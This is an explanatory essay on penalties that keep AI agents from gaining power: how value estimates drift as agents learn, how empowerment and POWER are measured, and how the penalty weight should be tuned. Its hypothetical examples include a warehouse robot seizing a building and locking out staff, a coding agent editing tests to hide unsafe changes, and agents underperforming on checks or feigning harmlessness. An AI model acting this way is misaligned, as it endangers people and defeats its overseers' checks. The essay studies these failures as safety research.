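The simplest check, like the earlier test of drift, uses saved copies of the agent. The designers compare the current agent's value estimates with those of a copy saved when they were satisfied with its behaviour. For the warehouse robot, the copy would estimate the no-op's value at 10 and the current agent would estimate it at 30. The goals must stay the same, which would rule out comparing agents from different SafeLife trials.

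A rise between the two copies doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has gained an ability. If the robot could always have earned 30 by its everyday methods but had underestimated them, correcting the error would also triple the estimate. This would be a serious problem for an agent that learns from scratch, because almost any later estimate would look like enormous growth compared with its first ones. The saved copy may also give meaningless values for situations unlike those it was trained on, and a discovery often leads an agent into such situations.

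The timing of the check also matters. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes an agent that keeps its value estimates when it becomes aware of a new action or a new feature of its environment, on the reasoning that the true values are probably closer to those estimates than to an arbitrary alternative. The estimates change only later, as the agent tries the action or observes the feature. Designers who checked such an agent on the day of its discovery would find no growth. If they replaced the saved copy every week, they would be back to small steps, because an agent that improved by 1% a week would pass every check on its way to a hundredfold rise. They need to keep the original copy alongside any newer ones.

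Another approach is to fix a set of test situations and goals, have each version of the agent pursue them, and record its scores. The thirty random goals from the gridworld tests could be used in a small environment. These scores don't depend on what the agent believes about itself, so comparing them would show whether it had improved or only corrected its estimate. They would also show if an agent was better than it thought.

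If a test score has a maximum, a large gain in power may only move it from 0.99 to 0.999, as described earlier. A test also covers only what its designers put into it. A simulated warehouse would contain the real password flaw only if someone had copied it there without noticing, so the robot's scores might not change when it learned to control the building. If a high score led to a heavier penalty, a capable agent would also have a reason to do badly on the test.

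Neither check identifies the action that gave the agent its power. To find it, designers could keep a log of past situations and actions and recalculate the penalties with the agent's new estimates. Suppose the robot accepted the fault-reporting password three months ago. It then valued accepting the password at 10.02 and refusing it at 10, a ratio of 0.002. With its present knowledge, the values are 30 and 10, and the ratio is 2. The routine action from the earlier table would still have a ratio of 0.05, because the discovery tripled the value of both the action and the no-op. Recalculating therefore identifies the actions whose relative effect the agent had misjudged.

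Recalculating the penalty once the outcome is known would also tend to increase penalties on average, even if the agent's original expectations were unbiased. Suppose a robot can open a sealed crate that is equally likely to raise its attainable utility from 10 to 14 or lower it to 6. The average is 10, the same as for the no-op, so the penalty for opening it is zero. Once the robot knows what was inside, the ratio of the change to the baseline is 0.4 in either case. The formula takes the absolute value after averaging, so the possible gain and loss cancel only while the outcome is unknown.

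The log has to contain whatever turned out to matter, and a log from before a discovery often won't. In the 2019 method, when the agent learns that a new feature is relevant, it treats any old record that lacks the feature as if the feature had been absent. If the log never mentioned which systems the password opened, the method would treat the robot as having had no access to them, and the recalculated penalty for accepting the password would stay near zero. Designers would have to reconstruct the missing facts. They would also need the agent to estimate what would have happened if it had refused the password, which nobody observed.

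Credit is hard to divide when several actions combine. If the robot needed both the password and a network cable to reach the management system, refusing either would have left its power at 10. Re-scoring would give each action a ratio of 2, so the designers would count the same gain twice.

Penalizing the agent for the new total would also create a bad incentive, because a robot that expected a penalty of 1.34 for learning that its password was dangerous would have a reason not to find out. That might keep it from trying the password on other systems, which is good. But it would also discourage it from checking whether something it did months ago had given it access it shouldn't have, and from reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it.

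## Do penalties on reachable states or empowerment drift in the same way?

A power penalty could measure which states an agent can reach, how many different futures its actions can produce, or how well it could do on average across a wide range of goals, instead of attainable utility. If the penalty compares acting with doing nothing, a discovery such as the warehouse robot's still cancels out because it improves both branches. But the values being compared can change a great deal when the agent learns of new options, and they change differently for each of the three measures.

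### Reachable states

Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. They write R(x; y) for how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. If travel time doesn't matter, this is the probability of ever getting there. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

```
penalty = (1 / |S|) × sum over all states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )
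```

|S| is the number of states, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability. The divisor doesn't grow with the agent's skill, as attainable utility's reference does, but it does grow with the agent's model of the world. Suppose the model has 10 states and an action puts 2 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.2. If the agent then learns of 10 more states that the action doesn't affect, the penalty drops to 2/20, or 0.1. If the action also blocks the way to all 10 new states, the penalty rises to 12/20, or 0.6.

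Describing the same world in more detail can change the average too. Suppose a room has five squares for the agent to stand on and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes 10 states. Breaking the vase puts 5 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. A more detailed model might include nine arrangements of the shards, which makes 50 states. If the agent can't move the shards, it can reach 5 of the 50 after breaking the vase, and the penalty is 0.9. If it can sweep them into any arrangement, it can reach 45, and the penalty is 0.1.

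Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states, because the full calculation is impractical outside small grid worlds. A fixed set would keep the divisor constant, but states the agent discovered later wouldn't count.

In their experiments, the agent initially estimated that no state could be reached from any other, and raised its estimates as it saw how states were connected. Early in training, it would therefore incur no penalty for destroying a route it had never seen. The researchers chose the penalty weight from eight values between 0.1 and 300 based on performance over the last 100 of 10,000 episodes, so the weight suited an agent that had finished learning.

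The formula also leaves out gains. In a test with an off-switch and the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for changes in both directions left it alone. Once the warehouse robot knows what its password opens, a loss-only penalty would also penalize it for handing the password back, even though it incurs no penalty for gaining access to the building.

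### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry about what it will sense some steps later. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) treats the agent as sending a message through the world to itself, with its actions as input and later sensor readings as output. If nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart.

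Suppose a robot on an open grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. It then discovers a passage that brings three more cells within two steps, for a total of 16, which raises its empowerment to 4 bits. The passage increases the number of reachable cells by 23% but empowerment by only 8%.

Each doubling of the options adds one bit, whether from 2 to 4 or from a million to two million. If designers penalized gains in bits, the penalty for a hundredfold rise would be 6.6λ, however many steps it took. With attainable utility and a re-measured reference, the penalty for the same rise is 4.6λ in small steps and 99λ in one leap. Penalizing bits would therefore remove the advantage of growing gradually, but it would also reduce the penalty for a single leap from 99λ to 6.6λ.

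A common objection is that the figure depends on how designers encode the agent's actions. Adding duplicate actions doesn't change it. For example, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes the usual practice of giving an agent the same actions everywhere and treating a walk into a wall as staying put, which duplicates the effect of standing still. Bundling several actions into one raises the figure. If the robot's designers count any pair of moves as one action, it can reach 41 cells in two actions, which is 5.36 bits, even though it moves no faster than before.

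Approximations of empowerment can also be sensitive to duplicate actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) argues against the easier calculation that treats every action as equally likely. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two outcomes, but the easier calculation gives only 0.08 bits.

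Dividing empowerment by its maximum possible value can hide growth, even though it seems to make agents comparable. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the maximum as the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. For the robot with five actions and two steps, that is 4.64 bits, so it scores 0.80 before it finds the passage. Suppose that, instead of finding the passage, it learns to move diagonally. It can then reach 25 cells, nearly twice as many as before, which gives it an empowerment of 4.64 bits. But with nine actions the maximum rises to 6.34 bits, so its score falls to 0.73.

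Dividing by the logarithm of the number of known cells is no better. If the robot knows only the 13 cells and can reach them all, it scores 1, and it still scores 1 after it finds the passage and can reach all 16.

In practice, an agent has to calculate empowerment from its own model of the world, and Salge and colleagues warn that a poor model skews the result. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) trained agents whose only reward was empowerment while the agents were still learning how their grid world worked. One kind of agent started by assuming that any action could lead to any state with equal probability. Under that assumption its actions make no difference, so it estimated zero empowerment wherever it had no experience, and it stayed where it started. Another kind, which learned its own description of the world from images, explored its first room but never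 got past the narrow exit.

For a penalized agent, the same estimates would make unknown places look like losses of power. A penalty on gains alone would not apply when the agent entered them, and the agent's estimate of its power would rise only after it had learned what it could do there.

Sharper sensors also raise measured empowerment. An agent that moves smoothly and without randomness has infinitely many possible outcomes, so researchers add a little artificial noise to keep its empowerment finite. According to *C-STEP* (2026), changing the size of the noise shifts every state's empowerment by the same amount, so the ranking of states doesn't change. Making the noise ten times smaller adds about 3.3 bits to every state. If two states start at 7 and 8 bits, the difference stays at 1 bit, but that difference divided by the lower value drops from 0.14 to 0.10.

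*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) defines an idealized learning agent's variational empowerment, an approximation of its true empowerment, as true empowerment minus the gap between the agent's behaviour and optimal behaviour. The approximation therefore rises as the agent learns and the gap closes, even if the world stays the same.

Empowerment also measures how many options an agent has, regardless of which ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent destroyed the sushi on the conveyor belt and put a vase in its place, its empowerment might not change, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the damage.

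### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, the figure keeps alternating between odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles. Their own measure, POWER, averages the best attainable reward over many possible reward functions:

```
POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]
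```

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s under R. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front corrects for the horizon, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient and can settle in any of k places. Its POWER is then the expected value of the best of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1). If the robot's whole world is the 13 cells, and then the 16, the measures compare like this:

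| Measure | 13 cells | 16 cells | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 13 | 16 | +23% |
| Empowerment | 3.70 bits | 4 bits | +8% |
| Empowerment ÷ log₂ of known cells | 1 | 1 | None |
| POWER, using only known cells | 0.929 | 0.941 | +1.4% |

The last row uses only the cells the robot knows about, but the definition of POWER assumes optimal play, so the robot's POWER was 0.941 all along if the passage was always there. POWER therefore measures what the environment allows and doesn't drift when the agent learns. However, it also counts abilities the agent will never have. Turner and colleagues note that some way of behaving would lead you to pick a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

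In an appendix, they replace optimal play with the best behaviour the agent knows for each goal. Their example is a small maze with an astronomical number of actions. Half of the actions at the start lead left, where the agent can easily reach either of two endings. The other half lead right, where one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. No agent is likely to find the third or fourth ending by trial and error.

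With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the maze has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. Once it has learned everything except the two special actions, it can choose among three endings and its POWER is 3/4. An agent that knows the whole maze has a POWER of 5/6.

Learning can also reverse which direction counts as gaining power. For the agent that doesn't know the special actions, going left is worth 2/3 and going right is worth 1/2. For the fully informed agent, going right is worth 3/4. A penalty using each agent's own POWER would therefore treat going right instead of left as a loss of power for the first agent and a gain for the second.

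Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that POWER calculated for optimal agents is approximately correct for nearly optimal ones. If an agent's behaviour is within ε of optimal for every reward function, its POWER is at most ε below the optimal value. Its ranking of two states by POWER can therefore differ from the optimal ranking only if the states' POWER values are within ε of each other. The bound is little help for an agent that hasn't yet made its most important discoveries, since its ε could be large.

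### The power of the people affected

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure people's power instead of the agent's, and want an AI to increase it, not merely avoid reducing it. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. It then raises each probability to a power greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. A person who could achieve any one of 13 goals with certainty scores 3.70 bits. Goals that nobody can achieve add nothing, so they don't dilute the score the way unreachable states dilute relative reachability.

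The AI needs a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. In the 2025 version, a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to pick better options. A parameter sets how reliably they do so, and designers could estimate it by observing people. The model also assumes that people cautiously plan for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes a model of human behavior as given and leaves open which one to use.

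The effect of new options depends heavily on this model. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of 13 options, each leading to a different goal, and is 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any particular wrong one. With squared probabilities, the person's power is 2.34 bits, and adding three options raises it to 2.39. If the person is only 7 times as likely to pick the right one, the same addition lowers their power from 0.82 to 0.70 bits, because the extra mistakes outweigh the benefit of more options. Power is highest with 19 options for the first person and 6 for the second.

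This reference needs updating as well. If practice made the less reliable person as reliable as the other, their power over the 13 options would rise from 0.82 to 2.34 bits without the AI doing anything. An AI still using the old model would keep offering about 6 options. If people lost skills, like the hospital staff who forgot how to write rotas, an outdated model would overstate how well they could manage without the AI. Heitzig and Potham warn in the 2026 paper that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

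The list of goals raises the same difficulty as the broken vase. Someone who can achieve 8 goals for certain has 3 bits of power. When a finer model splits each goal into two versions, that person has 4 bits if they can choose the version, but only 2 if chance decides. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham rejected goals made of single end states partly because such goals would behave badly as the model became more detailed.

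Leaving goals out altogether is worse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who can act for three steps and wants one of four outcomes. An AI can either let the person reach any of the four, or block all four and offer seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person's empowerment is 3.70 bits in the first case and 9 bits in the second, so an AI that maximized human empowerment would offer the switches.

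Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' guarantees about goal-based power apply to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. For deployed systems, they propose using records of what happened to compare how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a goal by chance. This avoids having to predict how people would pursue goals they don't have, but someone still has to record what each person was trying to do and add new goals to the list as people take them up. They recommend the check only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

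Measuring people's power can also miss growth in the AI's power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares its findings with a person, some of which only the AI can understand. The person's power might rise a little while the AI's rises far more. The 2026 paper leaves open whether that would be a problem if nobody lost power as a result.

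## When does a penalty weight that was safe stop being safe?

Suppose designers had a perfect measure of power, which gave a plan the same score however capable the agent became. The penalty weight λ they chose could still become unsafe, because λ determines which plans the agent prefers, and a more capable agent has more plans to choose from.

### How the allowance picks a plan

In 2020, Turner analysed this problem using the impact allowance A, the reciprocal of λ. As in the 2018 scheme, the agent compares whole plans, and a plan's utility on its task lies between 0 and 1. The plan's impact is its total penalty before weighting, and the agent picks the plan with the highest score:

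```
score = utility − impact / A
```

Doing nothing scores 0. The task reward may contain mistakes, so a terrible plan can have a high utility.

Suppose the warehouse robot's utility is the share of orders it delivers on time. Its ordinary plan is to fetch boxes, which has a utility of 0.5 and an impact of 1. It could also take over the building's management system, lock out the staff and command the other robots. The robot is not very good at commanding other robots, so this plan has a utility of only 0.6. Its impact is 10. At A = 1 both plans score below zero, so the robot does nothing. At A = 30 fetching boxes scores 0.47 and the takeover scores 0.27, so the robot fetches boxes.

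A plan with a higher impact wins once the allowance A exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. Fetching boxes beats doing nothing when A is above 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the takeover beats fetching boxes when A is above 9 / 0.1 = 90. Any allowance between 2 and 90 is therefore both useful and safe.

The takeover has to be better for the robot than its best alternative, which is harder than being better than doing nothing. Turner illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours, or $11.25 an hour. But the route takes three hours longer than mowing and pays only $25 more, so for someone who could do either job, the route is worth taking only if they value their time at less than $8.33 an hour.

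A good ordinary plan therefore keeps the robot from choosing a dangerous one. If a broken arm stopped the robot from fetching boxes, the takeover would only have to beat doing nothing, which it does at allowances above 10 / 0.6 = 16.7. An allowance of 30 would then become unsafe because the robot had lost an ability.

### What changes when the agent improves

Now suppose the designers choose an allowance of 30, and the robot gets much better at coordinating other robots. The takeover would deliver 90% of orders on time, so it outscores fetching boxes whenever A is above 9 / 0.4 = 22.5. At A = 30 the takeover scores 0.57, while fetching boxes still scores 0.47. The robot takes over the building, even though λ and the impact of each plan are unchanged.

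Other improvements move the threshold by different amounts:

| Change in the robot | Fetching boxes (utility, impact) | Takeover (utility, impact) | Takeover wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 1 | 0.6, 10 | 90 |
| Better at the takeover | 0.5, 1 | 0.9, 10 | 22.5 |
| Perfect at the takeover | 0.5, 1 | 1, 10 | 18 |
| Better at fetching boxes | 0.59, 1 | 0.6, 10 | 900 |
| Finds a takeover with less impact | 0.5, 1 | 0.6, 4 | 30 |
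| Does everything with half the impact | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 5 | 45 |

The robot becomes safer as it gets better at ordinary work, because a takeover would then gain it less utility. Getting better at the takeover can't push the threshold below 18, because utility can't exceed 1. If the designers had chosen an allowance below 18, no improvement at that particular takeover would have made it unsafe.

The cap on utility is essential here. One reader of Turner's analysis imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which the agent would choose at any ordinary allowance, and suggested a hard limit on impact instead. Turner replied that utility is bounded. The thresholds under a hard limit don't move when utilities change, but a hard limit ignores how little utility the agent might gain from a catastrophe. The robot could take over as soon as the limit reached 10, even while it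 was bad at taking over.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to expect dangerous plans to become more attractive as agents improve. They study agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect goal and are judged only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit. An unskilled agent would struggle to get a code change accepted, but a very capable one could loosen the safety limits and edit the simulator so that the tests still passed, which would risk a catastrophic blackout.

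They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallbacks the agent needs in case some outcomes are out of reach. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but an agent that generalized more flexibly might need far less information.

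More tools can also make a task reward less reliable. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of its work, only some of which its evaluators check. They prove that the agent neglects the unchecked aspects. They assume that each tool adds at least one thing to check, and that each pair of interacting tools adds another. If a tenth of all pairs interact, an agent with 10 tools has about 15 things to check, while one with 100 tools has about 595. Even if evaluators checked ten times as many things for the second agent, they would cover only about a quarter of the share they covered for the first.

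If λ expresses how much the designers distrust the task reward, as Turner and colleagues suggested, it should rise as the agent gains tools. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents start to undermine the evaluation, so more capability makes outcomes worse even with the same objective. Their model doesn't include a power penalty, so it supports a heavier weight only indirectly.

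### How much room is there?

Designers can't list every plan an agent might find. Turner worked out what they could guarantee from four numbers: the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, and the highest and lowest utilities of the reasonable plans.

Suppose every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10, and reasonable plans have impacts of at most 1 and utilities between 0.4 and 0.7. A catastrophe can't beat doing nothing until A exceeds 10, because its utility is at most 1. The best reasonable plan beats any plan with a utility below 0.4 once A exceeds 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, because its utility is at least 0.3 higher and its impact is at most 1 higher. The agent is therefore sure to choose a reasonable plan when A is between 3.3 and 10.

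The top of this range is three times the bottom, which Turner calls a buffer of 2. The general rule is:

```
1 + buffer = (smallest catastrophic impact / largest reasonable impact)
             × (highest − lowest reasonable utility)
```

In the example, this is 10 × 0.3 = 3. Turner also gives a sharper version, in which a catastrophe has to beat the worst reasonable plan instead of doing nothing. It then can't win until A exceeds 9 / 0.6 = 15, so the top of the range is 4.5 times the bottom and the buffer is 3.5. (Turner gives the buffer in this case as 4.5, which is the ratio before subtracting 1.)

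The rule assumes that the agent could carry out any catastrophe perfectly, so better execution can't use up the buffer. Discovering a catastrophe with a lower impact can:

| Smallest catastrophic impact | Buffer, simple rule | Buffer, sharper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No guarantee | 0 |

If each improvement in the agent lowered the smallest catastrophic impact by 20% and left the impact of reasonable plans unchanged, the simple guarantee would no longer hold after the fifth improvement.

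An allowance can still be safe after it loses the guarantee. Suppose the designers chose A = 8, and the agent then finds a catastrophe with an impact of 4. The guaranteed range now ends at 4, or at 5 with the sharper rule. But if the reasonable plan with a utility of 0.7 is still available, the catastrophe can't beat it until A exceeds 3 / 0.3 = 10, even with a perfect utility of 1. So A = 8 is still safe, but only because of that plan, and the designers would need to know that the agent still has it.

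An allowance can also end up outside the safe range while the buffer stays the same. If the agent learns to do everything with half the impact, the guaranteed range shifts from 3.3–10 to 1.7–5. The buffer is still 2, but an allowance of 8 is now above the range. Dividing impacts by a re-measured paperclip unit would prevent this if the unit also halved.

The guarantee also requires the measure to assign catastrophes a higher impact than reasonable plans. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is oxygen or poison. A heavy weight would shut the plant down, and a lighter one might let it release poison. Suppose the AI knows one reaction, with a utility of 0.6 and 3 units of harmless waste. It runs the plant once the allowance A exceeds 5. Then it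 discovers an equally productive reaction that releases 2 units of toxic waste. The toxic reaction scores higher at every allowance, so no choice of A would make the AI choose the harmless one.

### Loosening the allowance

Designers usually choose A by starting with an allowance so small that the agent does nothing, then raising it until the agent is useful. The buffer limits how large the steps can be. If the top of the safe range is three times the bottom, designers can double the allowance each time without skipping the range. If the range runs only from 3.3 to 4, doubling from 1.5 skips it by going from 3 to 6.

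The starting point also has to be safe. Turner described a puzzle in which a team has proved its system has a buffer of 1 and plans to start at A = 1. This plan is flawed because the buffer compares two thresholds without fixing the value of either, so A = 1 might already be too high. Turner suggested starting at the impact of making one paperclip and going up in steps of that size.

Armstrong and Levinstein had already objected that the safe range might be very narrow. They imagined designers who lower the weight λ a million times while the AI does nothing, and whose next step takes it past the safe range into danger. This could happen if the useful plan achieved very little. Suppose it has a utility of 0.05 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophe has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 20. The AI chooses the useful plan only when λ is between about 0.045 and 0.05. If designers start at λ =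 10,000 and subtract 0.01 at a time, the AI does nothing for the first 999,995 steps, which bring λ to 0.05, and then chooses the catastrophe at the next step, when λ is 0.04.

Cutting λ by 10% each time would have worked here, reaching 0.049 after 116 steps. But the designers wouldn't have known that 10% steps were small enough, and halving λ each time would have skipped the range. Lindner and co-authors say other common tuning methods have the same problem.

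Armstrong and Levinstein thought a worse problem was that there might be no safe range at all. If people notice anything an AI does, they may report and comment on it, and the news could affect economic policy or the future of AI. An AI that predicts this would find that even a modest plan has a large impact.

The robot example shows how this could close the range. After the robot's improvement, allowances between 2 and 22.5 are safe and useful. Suppose the robot also learns to predict the public reaction to anything it does, which adds 8 to the impact of both plans. Fetching boxes now beats doing nothing only above 9 / 0.5 = 18, while the upper limit stays at 22.5, because the takeover still beats fetching boxes above that point. If the reaction adds 12 instead, the takeover beats doing nothing above 24.4, but fetching boxes does so only above 26. As the allowance rises, the robot then switches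 from doing nothing directly to the takeover, so no allowance is both safe and useful.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, the agent pays a cost for moving away from a harmless, uninformed way of behaving. Their λ sets how strongly the agent pursues its imperfect goal, so raising it loosens the constraint, as raising A does here. However little information the designers supply, there is some goal and some setting of λ at which the agent does better than the uninformed behaviour, provided only that some of the equally promising uninformed behaviours turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't tell designers how to find that setting or how wide the safe range is, and the improvement might be tiny. The constraint also applies to the agent's behaviour, not its power.

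Armstrong and Levinstein preferred to keep the weight strict and exempt the effect the designers want. For example, the designers could exclude the contents of an AI's message from its measured impact. The message could still be very dangerous, and a more persuasive AI could presumably do more with it. In a more limited version, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the designers compare a world in which its pick does best with one in which a random pick happens to do best. A better AI would choose better stocks, but it would still have to leave the world looking as if someone had made a lucky guess.

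Turner, writing as TurnTrout, defended the gradual approach in 2018 while accepting some of the criticism. Nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until they try it, so Turner wanted designers to stop as soon as the system was useful. Abram Demski pointed out that greedy people would be tempted to keep going. Turner agreed, but saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe budget automatically without building in human values. Turner also preferred learning from trials to using a method with no adjustable budget, because nobody would know in advance how much impact that method allowed.

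Starting with a small budget also addresses the worry that an agent with a large one might pretend to be harmless. Turner expected a small-budget agent to perform as well as it could, since it had no reason to cooperate with versions that had larger budgets. This argument is weaker if the same agent stays in use as its budget grows, because it might then benefit from earning trust early.

### Does the search have to start again?

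After a gain in capability, designers should usually repeat the search, because an agent's good behavior at A = 30 is evidence only about the plans it could find and carry out at the time. The exception is an agent that has only become better at carrying out known plans and whose allowance is still inside the guaranteed range, but designers will often be unable to tell whether this is the case. Naiff and Goel warn that, even with a correct measure of impact, the safe and effective range may be unstable, and it is unclear whether people would notice leaving it.

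The designers need to tighten the allowance before the improved agent acts. In the example, the robot would choose the takeover at its first decision after improving, so its earlier behaviour would give no warning. The designers would have to return to a small allowance, install the improvement, and then loosen the allowance again. If an agent learns continually while it works, there is no obvious moment to do this. Its designers could pause its learning between searches, or choose an allowance low enough to prevent any catastrophe they think a later version might find.

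Stopping the first search early makes later gains in capability less dangerous. If the designers had started with an allowance of 0.5 and kept doubling it, they could have stopped at A = 4, when the robot would have become useful. Even a perfect version of the takeover wouldn't have scored highest until A reached 18.

Designers who re-measure the baseline after each gain but keep λ the same may unintentionally loosen the penalty. A similar effect occurs in language-model training, where a common penalty keeps a model close to a reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies periodic resets of that reference. Updating the reference k times in this way should lead to the same best policy as dividing the penalty weight by k.

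Designers could do much of the search in tests, where going too far does less damage. Lindner and co-authors suggest using a sequence of test environments that increasingly resemble the real one, for example by running a trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. As with the earlier tests for growth in power, this works only if the simulation includes whatever makes a dangerous plan possible.

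Repeating the search can also lead to a stricter setting. If the robot learned to fetch boxes with half the impact, it would become useful at A = 1 instead of 2. Designers who started again from a small allowance could then stop sooner. Keeping the old allowance would permit more impact than the robot needed.

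## Can the penalty weight be recalibrated automatically?

Designers have to notice each gain in capability before they can search for a new allowance by hand. Overman and Bayati propose a rule that adjusts the penalty weight λ after every step the agent takes. It raises λ when a step causes harm and lowers it slightly when a step doesn't. They drop the reference quantity because continually adjusting λ can make up for penalties that are too large or too small.

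### How the rule works

At each step, the main agent lists some possible actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person, and gives each one a utility score. Several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, simple checks or the Q-values of auxiliary goals, then score the same actions. The penalty for an action is the same sum of absolute differences as in attainable utility preservation, with the evaluators' scores in place of the agent's Q-values and the default in place of the no-op. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty.

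Afterwards the rule receives a loss between 0 and 1, which records how harmful the action turned out to be, and updates λ:

```
new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)
```

Here α is the tolerated loss rate and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. If one step in twenty has a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless, λ stays about the same.

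If the evaluators are separate models, the penalty no longer depends on the agent's estimate of its own prospects. The warehouse robot's discovery would then change the penalty only if the evaluators reacted to what the robot did next. But the penalty measures power only if the designers ask the evaluators to score power.

### Why the average loss stays near the target

The guarantee holds only if the default action never causes a loss, the rule receives the true loss immediately after each step, and every action except the default has a penalty above zero. The numbers of situations and actions must also be finite.

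Under these assumptions, a large enough λ always makes the agent choose the default. For example, an action worth 0.5 more than the default, with a penalty of 0.1, loses to the default once λ reaches 5. The largest such figure over all situations and actions is the safe weight. Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps:

```
average loss ≤ α + ((safe weight − starting λ) / η + 1) / T
```

Each step changes λ by η times the loss minus α. After T steps, the total loss is αT plus the net rise in λ divided by η, so a high average loss would require a large rise in λ. But λ can't rise far beyond the safe weight, because at or above that weight the agent picks the default, the loss is zero and λ falls. If λ starts below the safe weight, it never exceeds that weight by more than η, which gives the bound.

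With a safe weight of 5, a starting λ of 0 and the same α and η as before, the average loss is at most 56% after 100 steps, 10.1% after 1,000 and 5.5% after 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on how situations arise, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them. It also holds for an agent that improves over time, provided that the safe weight is large enough for every version of the agent.

The rule and the argument come from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). In one simulation, a robot had to cross a busy area without hitting pedestrians, and the rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided them. The robot hit someone when the step size was 50 but not when it was 100, 500 or 1,000. Their λ has different units, so these values aren't comparable with 0.1. They also point out that a safe setting may not exist, and that designers need knowledge of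 the particular problem to show that one does.

If the default causes harm, the rule can make things worse. Suppose nobody at the hospital remembers how to write a rota, and λ is already so high that the system doesn't publish one. The wards go unstaffed and the loss is 1, which raises λ. The system then skips the next rota too, and λ rises again.

Raising λ does not deter an action with zero penalty. Ofer's subagent, which keeps the penalty at zero by restricting the agent, would remain attractive however high λ went, but the rising λ would block ordinary actions that have penalties.

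### Does the rule make up for a change of scale?

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on a coding task in which weaker models scored a stronger agent's patches. The loss was 1 whenever the agent submitted a harmful patch. Adding evaluators enlarges the raw penalty because the penalty is a sum, so the number of evaluators is a convenient way to change the scale. With GPT-5.4 writing patches for 300 tasks and copies of GPT-5.4-mini scoring them, the shares of harmful patches were:

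| Evaluators | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 15% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 12.2% | 16.8% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 10.8% | 15.5% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.7% | 14.7% | 19.4% |

The largest gap is 2.2 points, although ten evaluators should produce roughly ten times the penalty of one. The single evaluator probably overshoots most because small penalties need a large λ, which takes longer to reach. The number of evaluators stayed the same within each run, so the results show that the rule can find a suitable λ for a given scale, but not how well it would adjust if the scale changed while the agent was working.

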